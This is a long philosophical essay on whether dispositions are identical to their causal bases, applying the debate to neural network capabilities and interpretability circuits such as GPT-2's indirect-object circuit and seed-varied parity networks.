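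It is doubtful that elasticity and the structure of the polymer chains have the same causal role. The chains also help explain why a rubber band burns and why it hardly conducts electricity, and we wouldn't normally count these among the effects of elasticity. A defender of the identity can reply that elasticity does have these effects, because it is the structure and the structure has them, and that we don't use the word "elasticity" when we explain a fire. This reply is consistent, but it assumes the identity that the argument was supposed to establish. Shoemaker himself came to hold instead that a disposition's causal role is part of its base's role.

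The same difficulty arises when one base underlies two dispositions. McKitrick gives the example of metals, in which electrical and thermal conductivity have the same causal base. If each is identical to that base, they are identical to each other. But diamond conducts heat extremely well and electricity very badly, so the two can't be the same property everywhere. Likewise, if the same weights gave a network two capabilities, type identity would make them a single capability, even though another network might have one without the other.

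Armstrong's and Shoemaker's arguments reach similar conclusions, but Armstrong can't simply add Shoemaker's principle to his own argument because they hold opposite views of what a property is. Armstrong holds that what a property does depends on the laws of nature, so the same molecular bonding could have had quite different effects under other laws. Shoemaker holds that a property has its causal role essentially, so anything with different effects would be a different property.

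### Elasticity in rubber and in metal

A metal rod can also be elastic, but it has no polymer chains. When someone bends it slightly, it springs back because its atoms form a regular lattice. This creates a problem for type identity, and Prior, Pargetter and Jackson gave the original argument for dispositions, using two bases of fragility. In the case of elasticity, these four claims can't all be true:

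- **A.** Elasticity is one property, which the band and the rod share.
- **B.** Elasticity in the band is the property of having polymer chains.
- **C.** Elasticity in the rod is the property of having an atomic lattice.
- **D.** Having polymer chains and having an atomic lattice are different properties.

Type identity seemed to require that elasticity is having polymer chains in one material and having an atomic lattice in another. Identity is transitive (if x is y and y is z, then x is z), so if "elasticity" refers to the same property in both cases, having polymer chains is having an atomic lattice. Nobody wants to accept that conclusion, because these are different properties.

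The same argument applies to networks. Suppose that GPT-2 small picks out "Mary" with one circuit and a second network does so with a different one. If the ability is a single property and is identical to the circuit in each network, then the two circuits must be the same, but by supposition they differ. One such pair of networks would be enough for the objection to type identity, though experiments have to determine whether any exists.

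### One loose word for several properties

John Heil rejects A. In his view, "elastic" is a moderately imprecise word that covers a range of similar properties. The band has one of them and the rod has another, so B and C are about different properties and no contradiction follows.

Rubber and steel behave differently enough to make this plausible. A rubber band can stretch to several times its length and recover, whereas a steel rod will stay bent or stretched after a far smaller change. When heated while holding up a weight, rubber contracts and steel expands. Someone who wanted to predict these effects would need two words that are more exact. Mellor reaches a related conclusion about fragility, which he thinks is not a real property, although he thinks temperature is.

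Applied to networks, Heil's reply implies that "can identify indirect objects" may cover several capabilities. GPT-2 small, for example, makes more mistakes when an inserted remark repeats "Mary". A network that solved the task by analysing the grammar might not make these extra mistakes. The two networks would get similar scores on ordinary sentences but would be disposed to behave differently on others. An evaluator who reported a single capability would overlook a real difference, and finding the two circuits might reveal it.

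The reply is less convincing when the behaviour is exactly the same. Two networks might both correctly add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99, one by storing all 10,000 answers and the other by adding the digits and carrying where necessary. If adding is the disposition to give correct answers in this range, nothing in that description distinguishes the networks. Heil could point out that they would respond differently to damage or further training, and so have different causal roles overall. But then almost any internal difference would make two capabilities distinct, and we could no longer say that two models can do the same thing merely because they succeed at the same task in the same conditions.

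Heil's reply therefore preserves the identity of capability and circuit, but it implies that two models with different circuits have, strictly speaking, different capabilities, even when both satisfy the same description. This may be reasonable to accept when the description is vague. It seems unreasonable when the description already states the task, the conditions and the required success rate, because such a description is too precise to cover two dispositions.

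### Identity within a kind

Lewis considered the same problem for pain. In humans, the state that plays the role of pain might be the firing of certain nerve fibres. Lewis imagined Martians with hydraulic bodies. When someone pinches a Martian, small cavities in its feet fill with fluid, and the inflated cavities make it groan and try to stop the pinching. In general, these cavities do for Martians what the nerve fibres do for us. Lewis concluded that pain is a different state in humans than in Martians. Jaegwon Kim defended a similar policy, which he called local reduction. He proposed identifying a property such as pain with a physical base separately for each kind of creature, where the members of a kind share the relevant structure.

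On this view, elasticity in rubber is having polymer chains, and elasticity in metal is having an atomic lattice. Like Heil, Lewis and Kim give up A, but they don't need the two materials to behave differently. Even if the band and the rod played the elasticity role in exactly the same way, "elasticity" would refer to different properties in the two materials, much as "the capital" refers to different cities in France and Japan.

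The corresponding claim about networks would be "the capability in this architecture is this circuit". This fits how researchers usually report their results, since those who study GPT-2 small don't make claims about every possible network. An engineer can also use the claim to work out what to look for in a second copy of the same model.

But an architecture may not be a narrow enough kind. It specifies the layers and heads and how they connect, but not the weights, which can differ between models with the same architecture. If two training runs produced different circuits, or further training changed the circuit, we would need a separate claim for each run or stage of training. In the extreme case, the kind would contain only exact copies of one set of weights. The identity might still be true, but we would learn nothing from it about any other model. We also can't define the kind as the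 networks that use this circuit, because the claim would then be trivial.

In his account of pain, Lewis imagined a madman who has the state that plays the pain role in ordinary people, although in him it has strange causes and effects. Lewis counted him as being in pain because the state plays that role in the population he belongs to. Extending this to capabilities, one could say that a model trained to refuse still has its old ability if it keeps the circuit that produces successful outputs in otherwise similar models. That would be a reason to look inside a model whose outputs don't show the ability. However, the verdict depends on which population we choose. Among models that had the same refusal training, the circuit doesn't typically produce successful outputs.

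The account also needs to explain what humans and Martians have in common when both are in pain. Lewis can say that each has a state that plays the pain role for its kind. He calls this shared feature the attribute of *having* pain and distinguishes it from pain itself. Two models with different circuits can likewise share the attribute of having an ability, though the ability is a different property in each. The higher-order theorist can agree with nearly all of this, but will say that the shared attribute is what we mean by "ability".

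### A disjunction of bases

We could instead keep A and identify elasticity with the property of having at least one of the bases, such as polymer chains or an atomic lattice. Claims B and C are then false, because elasticity is not the same property as either base alone. The band and the rod share elasticity because each has at least one of the bases. Two models with different circuits can share a capability for the same reason.

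Kim and Lewis doubt that properties of this sort can cause anything. Lewis, as quoted by McKitrick, says that a disposition is "too disjunctive and too extrinsic to occupy any causal role". Kim's worry is about evidence. "Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and tests on jadeite alone would give us little reason to expect the same results from nephrite. If a capability is a disjunction of unrelated circuits, we may learn equally little about a model with one circuit by studying ten models with another.

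McKitrick replies that the word "or" doesn't make a property unnatural. Every cat is either a female cat or a male cat, yet being a cat is a natural property. She also gives the example of opiates, which are chemicals with different structures that relieve pain in humans. They all bind to the same receptors in the brain, so it is reasonable to treat them as a single kind. She contrasts this with provocativeness. An animal might react aggressively to something because it is red, because it is swaying or because it smells of blood. The property of being red or swaying or smelling of blood is much less likely to appear in any causal law. She concludes that the defence works for some dispositions but not others.

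Capabilities may vary in the same way. Suppose several networks solve the indirect-object task with different attention heads, but all follow the same three steps as GPT-2 small. Their circuits would resemble the opiates, because they would share a method as well as the right answer. If another network had instead memorised a long list of sentences, a disjunction that also included its mechanism would be more like provocativeness.

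Another problem is that nobody could complete the list, because it would have to include every structure that could support the capability, even in networks that nobody will ever build. To decide whether a newly discovered circuit belongs on the list, we would ask whether it plays the right causal role. Since this role is what unites the disjunction, it is natural to define the capability by the role directly, as the higher-order theory does. And if the capability is the whole disjunction, finding the circuit in GPT-2 small identifies only one item on the list and leaves us far from knowing what the capability is.

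Token identity offers another escape. Mumford gives up the identity of types and claims only that this band's elasticity is this band's polymer structure.

### Could the base have been different?

The replies so far address dispositions that actually have several bases. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson have another argument, which would work even if every fragile thing in the world had the same structure. It uses one of Saul Kripke's ideas about names.

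Kripke calls an expression a rigid designator if it refers to the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, since we are still talking about Franklin when we ask what would have happened if he had never left Boston. "The inventor of bifocals" isn't rigid, because if someone else had invented them, the phrase would have referred to that person. So the statement "Franklin is the inventor of bifocals" is true but might have been false.

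If two rigid designators refer to the same thing, they both refer to it in every possible situation. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", for example, are both names for the planet Venus, so there is no possible situation in which Hesperus is not Phosphorus, even though astronomers had to discover that they are the same planet. It follows that if two rigid designators refer to different things in even one possible situation, they also refer to different things in reality.

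This is a problem for Armstrong because he says that his identities are contingent. He thinks that brittleness is in fact a certain microstructure, but that if a different property had played the role, brittleness would have been that property instead. McKitrick sets out the objection in steps, which for fragility and bonding α come to this:

1. It is contingent that bonding α is the base of fragility.
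2. So there is a possible situation in which something is fragile but doesn't have α.
3. So in that situation, fragility and α are different properties.
4. "Fragility" and "bonding α" are rigid designators, so if they referred to the same property in reality, they would do so in every possible situation.
5. Therefore, fragility is not α.

The objection to identifying a network's ability with its circuit applies if training could have produced the same ability with a different circuit, even if no such network exists. Restricting the identification to one architecture doesn't answer the objection if that architecture could have had the same ability with different weights.

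McKitrick replies that step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. If it is contingent that a property P is the base of a disposition, then something could have the disposition without P causing the manifestation. But that thing might still have P. Her example is negative charge. Suppose that charge has no deeper structure and is its own base. In another possible situation, negatively charged things might repel each other because of some complex structure. Charge would not be its own base in that situation, but nothing would both have negative charge and lack it.

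The reply succeeds against the argument as stated, but it gives Armstrong little support. McKitrick is defending the possibility of bare dispositions, which have no base distinct from themselves, and she notes that Prior, Pargetter and Jackson seem to have been arguing against someone like Armstrong. We can describe molecular bonding without mentioning fragility, and we can easily conceive of a fragile thing that lacks it, so we have good reason to accept step 2 whether or not it follows from step 1. The same is true of circuits, since we can describe a set of attention heads without mentioning the task, and a network that did the task without them seems clearly possible.

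Another reply accepts that "fragility" is rigid but denies that anything could be fragile without bonding α. Kripke distinguished fixing a word's reference from giving its meaning. We may pick out heat by the sensation it causes in us, but heat is the motion of molecules, and it would still have been that if nobody had been able to feel it. Bucknell (2015), in the thesis *Dispositions*, argues that conditionals such as "it would break if struck" similarly help us pick out the property a dispositional word refers to, without telling us what that property is. One could then say that fragility is α in every possible situation, and that things which break easily for some other reason only seem fragile.

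Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that if to be fragile is just to be such that one would break when struck, nothing can meet that condition and merely seem fragile. Bucknell describes this argument and objects that mimics refute its definition of fragility. He is right that the simple conditional fails, but it doesn't follow that fragility has a hidden nature as heat does. Nobody who learned that an eggshell and a wine glass have different structures would say that one of them had only seemed fragile. Capabilities are similar. If a second network identified indirect objects in all the same conditions as GPT-2 small, it would be odd to deny that it had the ability because its attention heads worked differently.

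Armstrong's best option is to deny that "brittleness" is rigid. He can treat it as short for "the property that plays the brittleness role", which, like "the inventor of bifocals", can refer to different things in different possible situations. Lewis took this view of the word "pain". The identity can then be contingent, because Kripke's rule applies only when both expressions are rigid. "The ability to identify indirect objects" would refer to one circuit in GPT-2 small and could refer to another in a different network.

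On this reading, two networks with different circuits share a description, since each has something that plays the role. Lewis accepts that they also share a property, that of having something that plays the role. Armstrong accepts fewer properties and might admit only the description. A report that both networks "have the ability" is true either way. If the shared property exists, Lewis and the higher-order theorist agree about what is in each network and disagree only about whether "the ability" refers to the circuit or to the property of having something that plays the role.

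## The theory that a disposition is a higher-order property

On the higher-order theory, which Prior, Pargetter and Jackson defend in *Three theses about dispositions*, an ability is the property that two networks with different circuits can share. For any disposition D with stimulus S and manifestation M:

> x has D if and only if x has some property B such that B and S together would cause x to M.

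In symbols, with $K(B,S,M,x)$ short for "B and S together would cause x to M",

$$D(x) \leftrightarrow \exists B\,[\,B(x) \wedge K(B,S,M,x)\,].$$

The variable B stands for properties, not for glasses or networks. McKitrick compares having D to being coloured. A tomato is coloured because it has a particular colour, red, but being coloured isn't the same property as being red.

Someone who believes in type identity could accept the formula, since it only specifies which things have D. Lewis gave a more careful version of the formula and left open whether D is B. The higher-order theory adds that D itself is the property of having some such B, so fragility, for example, is not the same property as any particular B.

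The condition that B has to meet is the causal role, and a property that meets it is a realiser. McKitrick illustrates the distinction with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In its first state, a ten-cent coin gets a Coke, while a five-cent coin gets nothing but switches the machine to its second state. In the second state, five cents gets a Coke, ten cents gets a Coke and five cents change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. This description fully specifies the role of each state without specifying the mechanism, so metal gears or wooden levers could realise the states. Similarly, a network that adds digit by digit must keep track of whether it has a one to carry, and quite different patterns of activation could do that.

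People who study networks use "the capability" for both the realiser and the higher-order property. An engineer who locates a capability in the last four layers means the realiser, because only the realiser is in some layers and not others. Someone who reports that two models with different circuits share a capability means the higher-order property. Either usage is harmless unless an argument switches between them. If an experimenter destroys a circuit, the network loses the capability in the engineer's sense, but it may keep the higher-order property because something else in it plays the same causal role.

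What counts as a realiser also depends on which property one starts with. McKitrick suggests that being green might itself consist in having some way or other of reflecting light, which would make being coloured a property of a still higher order. "Name-mover head" likewise describes what a head does, and many different sets of weights could fit that description.

The theory assumes that we can distinguish properties quite finely. McKitrick follows Lewis in treating a property as a class of actual and possible things. On this view, being coloured is the same property as being red, blue, green or some other colour, because the same things belong to both classes. A disposition would likewise be the disjunction of all its possible bases, and the two theories would differ only in how they describe it. McKitrick thinks the higher-order description is better when playing the role is the most noticeable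 thing the members of the class have in common, which seems true of capabilities.

### The argument that every disposition has a base

On the higher-order theory, a glass isn't fragile unless it has some property that would help to cause it to break. The theory would therefore give the wrong answer if things could have dispositions without bases. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that they can't. As McKitrick reconstructs it, the argument is roughly this:

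1. Suppose that the world is deterministic and that a glass is fragile, though nobody has struck it.
2. Since the glass is fragile, it would break if someone struck it.
3. To assess this conditional, we consider the possible situations most like our own in which someone strikes the glass. They have the same laws of nature as ours, so they are deterministic too.
4. In those situations, the laws and the earlier conditions settle whether the glass breaks. If they settled that it survived, it wouldn't be fragile, so they must settle that it breaks.
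5. Therefore, something causally sufficient for the breaking is at work in those situations, and the glass has a causal base.

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson extend the argument to indeterministic worlds by allowing a base to determine only the chance of the manifestation.

Step 2 assumes the simple conditional analysis, which finks and masks refute. McKitrick's own objections concern step 5. Lewis defines determinism as the claim that no two possible worlds that obey our laws are exactly alike up to some time and different afterwards. This doesn't imply that any event has a cause, but the argument needs every event to have one. Even if every event does, the cause of the breaking might lie wholly outside the glass. The argument also concerns a situation in which someone strikes the glass, so it doesn't show that the glass has the relevant property beforehand. Martin's dead wire, for instance,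 acquires its base only when a conductor approaches.

Hoffman, in *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, defends a stronger thesis, that every disposition of a physical object has a basis in the object's intrinsic characteristics. He holds that if a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way, a law of nature connects the response to some characteristic of the thing. J. L. Mackie imagined two glasses alike in every intrinsic respect, only one of which breaks when struck. Hoffman replies that there might be a law about one glass in particular, in which case the basis of its disposition could be the characteristic of being that glass.

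This reply protects the thesis, but a basis of that kind would explain nothing. If two exact copies of a network gave very different scores to the same prompt, engineers would look for a difference in the hardware or software rather than consider a special law that applied to only one copy.

The gaps that McKitrick finds are easy to fill for networks. We know that a network's scores have causes, because people built the machinery that computes them. The weights are among those causes and were there before the prompt arrived. So if a network reliably adds without outside help, it has a base for adding. But the argument shows only that some base exists. The smallest one might be nearly the whole set of weights, and we might be unable to describe it as a circuit.

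### One base for two dispositions

The example of electrical and thermal conductivity showed that type identity also has trouble when one base underlies two dispositions. If other things have one of the dispositions without the other, the base can't be identical to both. The higher-order theory avoids this problem because having a property that plays one role differs from having a property that plays another, even if a single property plays both roles, just as being a club's treasurer differs from being its secretary even if one person does both jobs.

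McKitrick mentions the example only in passing, and an appeal to shared bases is not among the three main arguments she finds in the 1982 paper for distinguishing dispositions from their bases. The example also simplifies the physics. In most metals, mobile electrons carry the current and most of the heat, but vibrations of the atomic lattice carry some of the heat too. The two bases largely overlap but are not identical, so someone who accepts type identity can deny that the dispositions share a base.

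Electric charge seems to be a clearer case. Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, lists several dispositions of a charged object: to undergo a force in an electric field, to exert a force on other charged objects, to undergo a different force when it moves through a magnetic field, and to have a magnetic moment when it moves in a circle. Charge can't be identical to each of these dispositions, because they differ from one another and charge is no more closely connected with one than with the others. But nothing has one of them without the others, so one could say that they are a single property described in four ways. The argument therefore needs two dispositions that share their entire base in one thing, and another thing that has only one of them.

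Researchers have found networks that use the same components for different tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that the indirect-object circuit from GPT-2 small largely reappeared in the larger GPT-2 medium. They then traced the circuit for a second task, in which the network reads a list of coloured objects and must name the colour of one of them. About 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same, but the heads that stop the network from copying the wrong name did little in the colour task. When the researchers adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make the colour circuit behave more like the indirect-object circuit, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

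A more recent example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), which describes the activity of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in terms of features, which are patterns that people can often interpret. One feature was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was also active in some texts with no explicit sum, such as a journal citation in which the model could work out the year from the volume number.

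Neither result fully supports the argument. In GPT-2 medium, the circuits overlap but are not identical, and the improvement from adjusting four heads suggests that the differences matter. In Haiku, the shared feature is only part of what the model needs for either task. The model must also recognise a sum in one task and a citation in the other, presumably using some different components. These findings do show that a single component can't be identical to each capability it serves, but a defender of type identity can say that the capability is the whole base rather than the component.

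How much we include in a base therefore matters. If we include all of a network's weights, every capability in the network has the same base, and type identity would make them all one capability. If we include only what a task requires, capabilities as different as adding and reading citations will rarely have exactly the same base.

We can avoid this problem by choosing dispositions that are more alike. A network might add by a general method, so that exactly the same components produce "57" in response to "23 + 34" and "58" in response to "24 + 34". The dispositions to give these two answers are different, because another network might have memorised one answer and not the other. But in the first network they have the same base, so type identity seems to imply that they are the same disposition.

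Someone who follows Lewis and identifies a disposition with its base separately for each kind of thing can accept this. The two descriptions would pick out one property in the network that calculates and two in the network that memorises. That is consistent, but then we can't tell from their descriptions whether two capabilities are different. On the higher-order theory we can, because the difference in stimulus and manifestation is enough to make them different.

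### Is there anything left for a disposition to cause?

If a disposition is distinct from its base, it becomes hard to see what the disposition causes. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson conclude that it causes nothing, which is their impotence thesis. McKitrick sets out the reasoning, which she calls the "no work" argument, in five steps:

1. Every disposition has a causal base.
2. The disposition is distinct from its base.
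3. Given the stimulus, the base is sufficient for the manifestation.
4. If a set of properties is sufficient for an effect, no other property helps to cause it.
5. Therefore, the disposition doesn't help to cause its manifestation.

Step 4 is the exclusion principle. As Prior, Pargetter and Jackson put it, given the base, "there is nothing left for any other properties to do".

Suppose a network answers "23 + 34" with "57", and someone explains that it got the sum right because it can add. If the argument is sound, some circuit caused the answer, not the ability to add. By the same reasoning, fragility has never caused a glass to break. Many philosophers think of beliefs and desires as complex dispositions. If they are right, the argument implies that a belief that it is raining never causes anyone to open an umbrella.

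The impotence thesis also conflicts with distinctions we ordinarily make between dispositions. McKitrick repeats an example of Ned Block's in which a metal rod heats up and sets off a bomb. Because of the rod's composition, its electrical conductivity rises whenever its thermal conductivity does. It seems that the rise in thermal conductivity helped cause the explosion and the rise in electrical conductivity did not, but the impotence thesis implies that neither did.

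### The dormitive virtue

People were suspicious of dispositional explanations long before the exclusion principle. In Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire*, a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to make them sleep. The joke suggests an argument against treating dispositions as causes. By definition, something dormitive tends to cause sleep, so the connection between the power and the sleep seems to be a matter of meaning, not causation.

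McKitrick replies that how we describe a cause doesn't affect what the cause does. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but the fire still had a cause. Kistler adds that only the general statement about opium is true by definition. If a particular woman smokes opium and falls asleep, it doesn't follow from the meaning of "dormitive" that the opium put her to sleep. She might have taken an antidote and fallen asleep for some other reason.

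"Because it can add" is also informative. It rules out that the network guessed or was following an instruction to answer "57" to everything, and it gives us reason to expect correct answers to other sums. Frank Jackson similarly accepts that when we say a glass broke because it was fragile, we learn that the breaking was due to the nature of the glass and not to something peculiar about the blow. But he thinks that this makes fragility relevant to an explanation without making it a cause.

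Jackson's reason is a principle he takes from Hume, that a property has its effects only contingently. Every possible fragile thing has some property that would make it break when dropped. So if fragility itself caused the breaking, Jackson argues, it would do so necessarily, which the principle rules out. McKitrick points out that although every possible fragile thing has *some* property that would make it break, it doesn't follow that this property is fragility in every case. She also doubts the principle, since it isn't obvious that something could be negatively charged without being disposed to repel other negative charges.

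Molière's joke is still a fair criticism of anyone who cites a disposition when asked for a mechanism. "It can add" is useless as an explanation of how a network adds, though it is a reasonable answer if we ask whether the network's success on one sum was luck. The exclusion principle is the more serious threat to the view that dispositions are causes.

### Two sufficient causes

The exclusion principle is attractive because we don't expect effects to have more than one sufficient cause. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, his death is overdetermined, which is an unusual coincidence. Block objects that if dispositions and their bases were both sufficient causes, there would be "bizarre, systematic over-determination".

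Jonathan Schaffer argues in *Overdetermining Causes* (2003) that overdetermination is common. When a heavy rock breaks a window, one part of the rock would often have been enough, and so would another, yet nobody finds this bizarre. If he is right, we shouldn't reject a cause just because something else was sufficient for the same effect.

Schaffer's argument shows that an effect can have several sufficient causes, but it leaves open whether the ability to add is one of them. The parts of a rock each supply some of the force that hits the window, whereas it isn't clear that an ability supplies anything beyond what its realiser does. The fact that overdetermination is common is no reason to think that the rock's colour helped to break the window.

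McKitrick gives a different reason for not worrying about coincidence. Two assassins firing together is surprising because they are independent of each other. But a disposition and its base are properties of a single thing, and having the base guarantees having the disposition, so their occurring together is no more surprising than a crimson cape also being red.

McKitrick then argues directly against the exclusion principle. Suppose a cape provokes a bull. The cape reflects light in a certain way, which makes it a particular shade of crimson, which makes it crimson, which makes it red, which makes it coloured. If only one of these properties can help provoke the bull, there seems to be no way to decide which one. In another example, adapted from Stephen Yablo, a crude scale shows only whether a package weighs more than 20 pounds. It indicates that a 21-pound package is too heavy. McKitrick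 thinks both weighing 21 pounds and weighing more than 20 pounds helped cause this result.

Saying that only the most basic properties cause anything would rule out circuits too, because the weights of a network realise its circuit, and the physical states of a computer's memory realise the weights. If a sufficient cause at a lower level excludes the ability to add, it excludes the circuit as well. The same is true of the molecular bonding that Prior, Pargetter and Jackson regard as the real cause when a glass breaks, because the bonding depends on the behaviour of electrons. So the exclusion principle can't be used to show that the circuit was the cause rather than the ability, unless there is some reason not to apply the principle to circuits.

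This seems to be the best objection to the "no work" argument, but it leaves open which higher-level properties are causes. McKitrick tentatively proposes that a causally effective property is one that belongs to a set of properties that is sufficient for the effect and contains nothing superfluous, and she allows that there may be several such sets. She admits that this account counts too many properties as causes. Suppose that a refrigerator cools whenever it hums, so that it has the property of being such that, if it hums, it cools. This property and the humming are together sufficient for the cooling, but the humming doesn't cause the cooling.

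### Causes that fit their effects

Yablo (1992), in *Mental Causation*, offers a way to choose between more and less specific properties as causes. He imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle. Being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. Yablo therefore regards redness as the better candidate for the cause because it is proportionate to the effect, meaning that it is specific enough to produce the effect and no more specific than the effect requires.

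This seems to favour the ability to add over the circuit, because the network would still have answered "57" if a different circuit had realised the same ability. But answering this one question didn't require a general ability to add either. A disposition to answer "23 + 34" with "57" would have been enough, and citing that disposition would be as unhelpful as citing the dormitive virtue.

Which property is proportionate depends on the effect we want to explain. If a network answers 990 out of 1,000 varied sums correctly, its general ability to add fits that effect quite well. If all ten mistakes occur in sums that involve carrying twice, we need to mention the circuit to explain why, because other networks that can add would make different mistakes. So proportionality gives more support to explaining the network's overall success by its ability to add than to explaining a single answer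 that way.

The comparison with colour is imperfect. A scarlet thing must be red, whatever the laws of nature and whatever else is true of it, but a circuit makes a network able to add only if the rest of the network gives it suitable inputs and uses its outputs.

### Instances and powers

If causes are instances of properties, and not the properties themselves, one can avoid the impotence thesis by appealing to token identity. One could accept that the ability to add and the adding circuit are different types, but say that this network's ability to add is identical to this network's circuit. Since the circuit caused the answer, so did the ability. McKitrick discusses a version of this reply by Cynthia and Graham MacDonald and argues that it counts too many properties as causes. By the same reasoning, the package's weighing 21 pounds is identical both to its weighing more than 20 pounds and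 to its weighing less than 30 pounds, so we would have to say that its weighing less than 30 pounds tipped the scale.

She also doubts the identity because an apple might change from one shade of red to another as it ripens. Its original shade would be gone, but its redness would have lasted throughout. Similarly, if further training gradually replaced a network's adding circuit with another, and the network kept adding correctly throughout, its ability to add would outlast the original circuit. A defender of token identity could reply that the network had one instance of the ability after another, but it is more natural to say that it kept the same ability.

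Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson reply that one property realises another when the causal powers of the realised property are a subset of those of the realiser. An adding circuit gives a network the power to answer sums correctly. The circuit may also give the network the power to work out dates, and to fail in a particular way when someone ablates a certain head. The ability to add includes only the power to answer sums. When the network answers "57", it exercises a power that belongs to both the ability and the circuit, so we don't have to choose between them as the cause of the answer.

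The subset view gives "because it can add" its most straightforward causal reading. It also explains why citing the ability can be more informative than citing the circuit: citing the ability picks out the power that mattered and leaves out the rest. But Prior, Pargetter and Jackson could object that the power to answer sums belongs to the circuit alone, and that having some property with this power doesn't confer the power a second time. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what a property is. If a property is just a set of powers, as Shoemaker's principle suggests, then the ability to add has as good a claim to be a property as the circuit does. But accepting this changes the theory, because the ability is then a property with certain powers of its own rather than the property of having some other property with those powers.

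Kistler rejects the distinction between the disposition and its cause at an earlier step in the argument. The word "fragile" refers to a property by its role, but it doesn't follow that fragility is a second property in addition to the one that plays the role. Armstrong would agree with this, but he holds that the property that plays the role must belong to the thing's microscopic parts, which Kistler denies.

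Kistler gives an example from Roger Shepard's work on colour vision in the 1960s. People judge red and violet to be more like each other than either is like green. These judgments make sense if we represent colours roughly on a circle, but not if we represent them along a line in the order of the rainbow, because red and violet would then be at opposite ends. He takes the circular arrangement to be a real feature of the perceiver that helps to cause the judgments, whichever neurons turn out to be responsible for it.

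In the same way, the ability to add might be a property of a whole network that causes correct answers, while the network's parts determine that it has this property. But Shepard described the arrangement of colours in enough detail to predict many particular judgments, whereas "whatever makes the network add correctly" predicts only correct sums. A comparable account of addition would need to describe how the network as a whole represents numbers.

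### Explanation without causation

In *Program Explanation* (1990), Jackson and Philip Pettit accept that higher-order properties do not strictly cause events, but argue that they can still explain them. When boiling water cracks a flask, a particular molecule hits the glass hard enough to break a bond. The water's temperature does not break the bond, but it makes it practically certain that some molecule will. Jackson and Pettit compare the temperature to a computer program, which ensures that suitable events occur in the machine without being one of them, and say that the temperature "programs for" the cause.

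On this view, a network's ability to add "programs for" a cause of the correct answer, meaning that any network with the ability must have some mechanism that produces correct sums. That mechanism caused the network to answer "57". The explanation also implies that a network with a different mechanism for adding would have given the same answer, which a full description of the circuit might not show.

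McKitrick worries that a property can too easily count as relevant to an explanation. If Johnny owns a white baseball and a yellow foam ball, we can usefully explain a broken window by saying that he threw the white one, although the colour didn't break anything. Program explanation requires more, because the property it cites must ensure that something is present to produce the effect. Outside Johnny's collection, being white doesn't ensure that a ball is heavy enough to break a window, but any network that can add must have something that produces correct sums.

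A supporter of the higher-order theory can therefore accept the impotence thesis and still say that the network got the sum right because it can add. On this reading, "because it can add" means that the network contained some suitable cause, without identifying it. An evaluator often knows only this much, which is enough to predict how the network will do on the next sum. But an engineer who wants to change the network's answers by intervening on the cause needs to know what the cause is, since two networks that can both add may need quite different interventions.

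## Experiments on networks that share a capability

To support the objection that one disposition can have several bases, researchers need real networks that do the same task by different means. They can look for them by training the same kind of network several times. Training starts from random weights, and a number called the seed fixes the random choices, so two runs with different seeds normally end with different weights. But the weights could differ in ways that hardly affect how the networks work, so researchers have to compare the circuits to find out whether they differ too.

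### Thirty networks that track parity

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compare circuits by counting how many components it takes to carry the answer. They first trained thirty recurrent networks independently. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a short list of numbers as a memory, which in these networks consisted of six hidden units. Each network read six binary digits and reported, after each one, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even (the running parity). All thirty reached 100% accuracy.

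They used interchange interventions to find the units that carried the parity. They gave a network three digits (the base) and, separately, another three (the donor). They copied the donor's values into some of the hidden units, left the base's values in the rest, and let the network read three more digits. For example, the base might be 101, the donor 100 and the final digits 010. The base and the final digits together contain three ones, which is odd, but the donor and the final digits contain two, which is even. The intervention succeeds if the network now answers "even".

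There are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations of base, donor and final digits. Let $\mu_S$ be the success rate over all of them when the experimenters copy the set of units $S$. The size of the circuit at a threshold $\tau$ is the number of units in the smallest set that beats the threshold:

$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}.$$

The base and the donor have the same parity in half of the combinations, so copying no units would succeed about half the time. A useful threshold therefore has to be well above 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

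These networks have the same ability by any ordinary standard, because they give the same answers to all 64 possible sequences. But a network that needs four units can't store the parity in quite the same way as one that needs two. The difference might be small. Perhaps every network keeps a single parity signal and flips it whenever it reads a one, but some store the signal in two units and others spread it over more. Whether those would be different mechanisms depends on how finely we describe mechanisms.

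### The indirect-object task in six models

He and colleagues measured circuits for the indirect-object task in a similar way. They used GPT-2 small and five models with its architecture from Stanford's Mistral project, which differ from one another only in their random seeds. In each trial, the base and donor sentences differed only in the repeated name. If John gives the drink in the base, Mary gives it in the donor, so the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". The experimenters ran the base sentence but replaced the outputs of some attention heads at the last word with their outputs from the donor sentence. The trial succeeded if the network then ranked the donor's answer above the base's.

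For each model, they took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 combinations of them on 2,048 pairs of sentences. They also tested every single head and every pair among all 144 heads, in case a smaller circuit included heads outside the 14. The table gives the success rate of the best set of each size.

| Model | Prefers the right name | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at 0.9 | Size at 0.95 |
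|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

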